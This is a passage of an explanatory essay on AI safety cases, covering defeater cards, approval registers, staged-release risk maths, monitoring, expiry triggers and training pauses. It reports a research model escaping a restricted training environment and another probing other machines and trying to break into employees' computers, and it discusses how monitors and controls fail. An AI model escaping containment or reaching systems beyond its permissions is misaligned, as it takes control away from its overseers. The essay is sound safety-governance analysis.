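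| Who? | A data analyst raised this and two engineers reviewed it. Nobody with clinical training has looked at it. |
| When? | From launch, and more often if conversations get longer. |
| Where? | The public chat window. The version for businesses ends each conversation after 20 minutes. |
| How? | Limit conversations to an hour until testers have completed 50 longer ones. Reopen the case if more than 1% of users get round the limit. |
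| Status | Open. The release manager accepts the remaining doubt until 31 March. |

The card does not mention Class C, yet the limit would protect some of the people Class C endangers, and the entry under "Who?" might prompt somebody to ask a psychiatrist. The card works because the staff replaced a general doubt about completeness with a fact about their tests. They can do this only where they know how far their tests went. If they had never measured the length of conversations, they would have had nothing to put on the card.

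The last line turns an open defeater into a residual doubt, with a named person and a date. Staff should also keep rejected defeaters, since a good reason for rejecting one in January may no longer hold after the users change. Gohar and colleagues recommend cards first for teams where one group writes the safety case and another maintains it, because the second group cannot ask the first what it had in mind.

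Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors fill the record with easy objections so that the case looks well tested. If 38 of 40 objection cards concern misprints and short server failures, at most two test the case seriously. A reviewer can counter this by writing down the three most damaging objections before opening the file, then checking whether the file includes them. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet studied how reviewers use them, so it is unclear how much the cards improve a review.

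### What the approver does not understand

A release manager may sign a safety case without understanding much of it, even if the case answers every recorded defeater. Barrett and colleagues propose a written statement in which the manager lists these gaps in a register. For each item, the manager records how well they understand it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and, separately, whether the decision depends on it.

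| Item | Understanding | Does the decision depend on it? | What the release manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the customer database encrypts its records | Its role only | No, the result of the extraction test is enough | Records the gap and moves on |
| Why results from short conversations should hold for long ones | Partial | Yes | Limits conversations to an hour |
| What makes the assistant agree with some users and correct others | None | Yes | Asks for an explanation, or postpones the release |

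Barrett and colleagues call a gap like the one in the first row "felicitous ignorance". If the decision does depend on the gap, the manager has to close it, rely on someone else's understanding, or not approve the release. A manager who relies on someone else has to write down why that person deserves trust. Writing "our chief engineer is happy with it" would not be enough, but "she designed the test, and two outsiders repeated it" might be.

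The third row is very close to class C, although the manager has never heard of that class. People can often notice that they don't understand a behaviour long before they can name a way it could hurt somebody. Barrett and colleagues suggest finding more such items by applying HAZOP guide words to the safety case itself. For example, applying "other than" to "users ask about orders and minor ailments" raises the question of what else users talk about.

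A manager who wants the release to go ahead has an incentive to write "fully" in every row. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose tests, such as defending the case without an AI tool or finding the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI tool wrote. A simpler check is to ask the manager what would happen to the verdict if conversations became twice as long. If the manager doesn't know, that gap is another entry for the register.

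### Safeguards that work without a name for the hazard

The fourth subclaim needs safeguards that reduce harm from any source. Staged release is the best understood, and aviation again supplies the mathematics. Rushby gives the probability of n flights without a critical failure as

q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)^n,

where q is the probability that the engineers left no serious fault and p is the chance of failure on each flight if they did. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, unless earlier flights have shown that p is small. A new type of aircraft enters service with only a few planes, so test flights can support the first six months, and those six months can support a larger fleet. Rushby takes this analysis from Strigini and Povyakalo, who worked out the most pessimistic value of p.

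The same reasoning applies to the assistant if q is the probability that no unlisted hazard can cause serious harm and n counts conversations. After r conversations without serious harm, the chance of reaching a total of n without any is

[q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^r].

Choosing the p that makes this chance smallest gives the highest possible risk of serious harm in the next stage:

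| Confidence that nothing serious is missing | Total use grows by half | Total use doubles | Total use grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 11% | 17% | 40% |

The staff have two percentage points to spare. At 90% confidence, they could let total use grow by half at each stage. Multiplying use by 1,000 would then take about 17 stages, compared with three if use grew tenfold each time. At 50% confidence, even growth by half could be too risky. These are worst cases, and the true risk may be much lower, but they show why a developer with a doubtful hazard log should expand use slowly.

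The calculation assumes that staff recognise serious harm before the next stage begins. If class C takes six weeks to make somebody ill and each stage lasts two weeks, the early stages provide almost no reassurance. The calculation also assumes that the first users resemble the later ones, and volunteers from the developer's own staff would not.

Limits on use keep the assistant inside the range that staff have tested. The one-hour limit is an example, and others could restrict its tools, its memory of past conversations or the number of copies that work together. Staff can set such limits without predicting what might go wrong. But users can get around the one-hour limit by opening a new chat, and it doesn't protect against a hazard that appears in the first five minutes.

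Broad monitoring means looking for changes rather than for listed hazards. The staff could track how long conversations last, how many take place at night, how often people return and how many letters come from relatives. This differs from the monitoring that OpenAI's guidelines require, which 卜 reports must catch a high share of the known types of misalignment. The guidelines also require developers to keep unalterable records of agents' interactions. Staff can later search these records for something nobody had thought of, as OpenAI did when it looked for earlier cases of agents sharing information.

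Monitoring many things produces false alarms. If a developer tracks 50 measures, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, staff will see at least one in about 39% of weeks. Staff can handle that many if each takes a day to investigate, but if nobody investigates them, the developer only appears to be monitoring.

Rollback limits how long a hazard can do harm. Suppose class C injures three people a day, and the developer takes 20 days to notice, two to decide and one to restore the old version, by which time 69 people have been injured. Restoring the old version instantly would spare three of them, while noticing in half the time would spare 30. Developers tend to practise the restoration, which is worth doing but is the shortest of the three delays here.

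Barrett and colleagues raised further timing problems for their invented robotics company, whose safety case relied on taking an AI coding agent offline. The agent could do damage after the company detected a problem but before it responded. The agent could also become more capable while the case was still in force, and even after it was taken offline, some of its code would remain in products that customers had already bought.

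A fallback can also be unsafe. Rushby mentions Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Its automation lost reliable speed readings and handed control to the pilots, who did not recover the aircraft. If the assistant transfers distressed users to a support desk that closes at six, the hazard moves to the desk, where the developer has even less information about it.

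These safeguards suit harm that is gradual, visible and reversible. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, before most committees could have met. A model that planted subtle flaws in code might leave every measure unchanged for months. A rollback cannot recover a stolen model or restore a life. The only general protection against such harm is a restriction that applies before anything goes wrong, such as not connecting the system to the internet or not giving it the tool.

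### Expiry dates and reopening

An expiry date catches slow changes that set off no alarm. If conversations get 2% longer every week, an alarm set for a weekly change of 10% will never sound, but after a year the average conversation will be 2.8 times as long. If the safety case expires every three months, somebody has to compare its description of use with real use each time.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This is weaker than an expiry date, because use continues if staff miss a reassessment, whereas an expired permission ends unless somebody renews it. The framework covers what OpenAI calls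 systemic risks, meaning catastrophic risks under Californian law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act, so a hazard like class C could easily fall outside it.

Renewal can become a formality too. If staff change only the date on the cover, letting the case expire has achieved nothing useful. They could require each renewal to include a new search for hazards, starting from a description rewritten since the last renewal.

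Other events should reopen a case before it expires. Gohar and colleagues note that existing systems for continuous assurance rely on triggers that somebody specified in advance and cope badly with changes in context. Nobody can specify "class C appears" in advance, so some of the triggers have to be general. For the assistant, the rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Who decides | What stops meanwhile |
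|---|---|---|
| Serious harm from a cause that is not on the log | The safety officer on call | The update, and users return to the old version |
| Anyone names a hazard that could add two points to the risk | The safety officer, within a day | Growth to new users |
| Use leaves the range that staff tested | Nobody, the rule is automatic | Growth to new users |
| A change to the model, its tools or its memory | Nobody, the rule is automatic | Release of the changed version |
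| The case expires | Nobody, the rule is automatic | Growth at once, and all use after two weeks |

In late 2024, Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed automating part of this with "dynamic" safety cases, which link the claims in an AI safety case to measurements so that software flags a claim when its measurement leaves the agreed range. The assistant's staff could link their first subclaim to the share of conversations that last over an hour. If that share rose from 4% to 9%, the software would mark the claim as unsupported, even if nobody had reported any harm. The software could not do this for an assumption that nobody had written down.

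OpenAI has the strictest published trigger discussed here. Its rule calls for pausing all related training runs when a new problem *might* invalidate the safety case, so staff do not have to prove the danger while training continues. The rule's weak point is the word "related", because which runs are related depends on the problem. If two models share training data but run on separate computers, a security flaw may affect only one of them, while a flaw in the data may affect both. A developer should list the connected runs beforehand, because once a problem appears, every team will have reasons to treat its own run as an exception.

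During its pause in August, OpenAI let some work on its Astra models continue where it met the new security requirements, kept a significant number of other jobs on hold, and gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the new environments. Giving that work priority makes sense, since a pause lasts longer than it needs to if it also stops the people investigating the hazard.

Alerts need faster rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, after which teams have another 30 to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic and reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool. An automatic pause helps when nobody answers, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders found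 the message board and judged that the evaluation could go on. For such cases, the assistant's developer could let one person stop a release but require two people to approve continuing after an alert, one of them from outside the team.

The kill switch itself has to work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that one failed in September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment.

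Before restarting, a developer can replay the old failure with the new safeguards. OpenAI did this with a small set of internal tasks in which a model had earlier pursued misaligned actions. The new monitoring caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed incident, a model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. A reviewer might well rate that as more severe. A replay also tests the safeguards only against the hazard that reopened the case, so the developer still needs to search for other hazards that the same gap let through.

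### Whether such cases deserve reliance

Bloomfield and Rushby defend the method because it makes people commit themselves. In Rushby's words, "this is where we make our stand". When authors have to state that the hazards they list are the only ones that matter, and explain why, reviewers have a specific claim to challenge. If authors write only that the evidence "suggests" safety, the gap in the argument could be any size.

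Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, objected in 2011 that people assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She preferred that engineers try to show it is unsafe. Rushby calls this confirmation bias the main objection to safety cases, and answers that several reviewers with different points of view should search for defeaters. This depends on how well they search, since the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and the hot duct still went unexamined.

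Rushby himself suspects that cases written from scratch for one system are unreliable, because too few people challenge them, and he would rather build on standards that have already worked. AI has no such standard yet. Developers who share a template would also share its omissions. If every British fuel depot had copied a good safety case in 2004, all of them would have left out the vapour cloud explosion. For now, a developer can keep using safety cases but follow Leveson's advice and have a separate group write the case against release. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did this with their counter-cases, and OpenAI's dissenting reports could serve the same purpose if the people writing them see real conversations and logs.

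In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, objected that developers cannot argue convincingly about threats they do not yet understand. The objection is right, and a well-written case would show this, because its claim to cover every hazard would have no support and the reviewer would have to reject it. This is a reason not to approve such systems based on a safety case, but it is not a reason against requiring one. However, if no honest author can meet the standard, everyone involved will be under pressure to lower it.

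Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in January 2025 that if extremely powerful AI arrived within about four years, companies were unlikely to produce safety cases that gave high assurance against catastrophe. Little has happened since to refute this, and in September 2026 OpenAI still described full safety cases for training as something to work towards. Moderate assurance can be enough for an assistant that the developer can withdraw in an hour, but not for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. A developer that uses the term "safety case" for both should state how much assurance each case claims to give.

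Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against the proposal that companies should keep developing AI until an auditor rejects a safety case. Deployment is not the only source of danger, since thieves could steal an unreleased model or the methods for making it. Westover also compares waiting for a rejection to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Both are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone to slow or stop development. A developer could widen its safety case to cover theft, or any other hazard somebody has named, but that would not help it stop faster after a rejection.

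Westover's more serious complaint is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to agree, and dangerous work would continue with their approval. He would prefer simple restrictions, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research, or a limit on the computing power used for such research. These restrictions would do for an industry what the assistant's developer needs its own safeguards to do, which is to reduce the danger from hazards that nobody has named, without anyone first having to show that a safety case is complete. They are also blunt, and Westover concedes that deciding how fast to go still requires risk assessment. A developer can accept such limits and write safety cases for what it does within them.

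Feakins and colleagues draw on older industries, where operators maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Developers who write a case once, for a release, have to be right about hazards when they know least about how people will use the system. If they maintain the case, they have to be right instead about how quickly they will notice and respond to hazards, which they can practise and measure. This helps little where the first accident is catastrophic. A reader of the assistant's safety case should ask about the last three times somebody reopened it, and be uneasy if there were none.

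Such a case also depends on the developer keeping its own rules. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026. A company may have good reasons to change such a rule, but readers can't count the conditions for stopping a release as a safeguard if the people who want the release can also rewrite them. The assistant's developer should therefore give its board or an outside body the final say over any change to the expiry date or the triggers.
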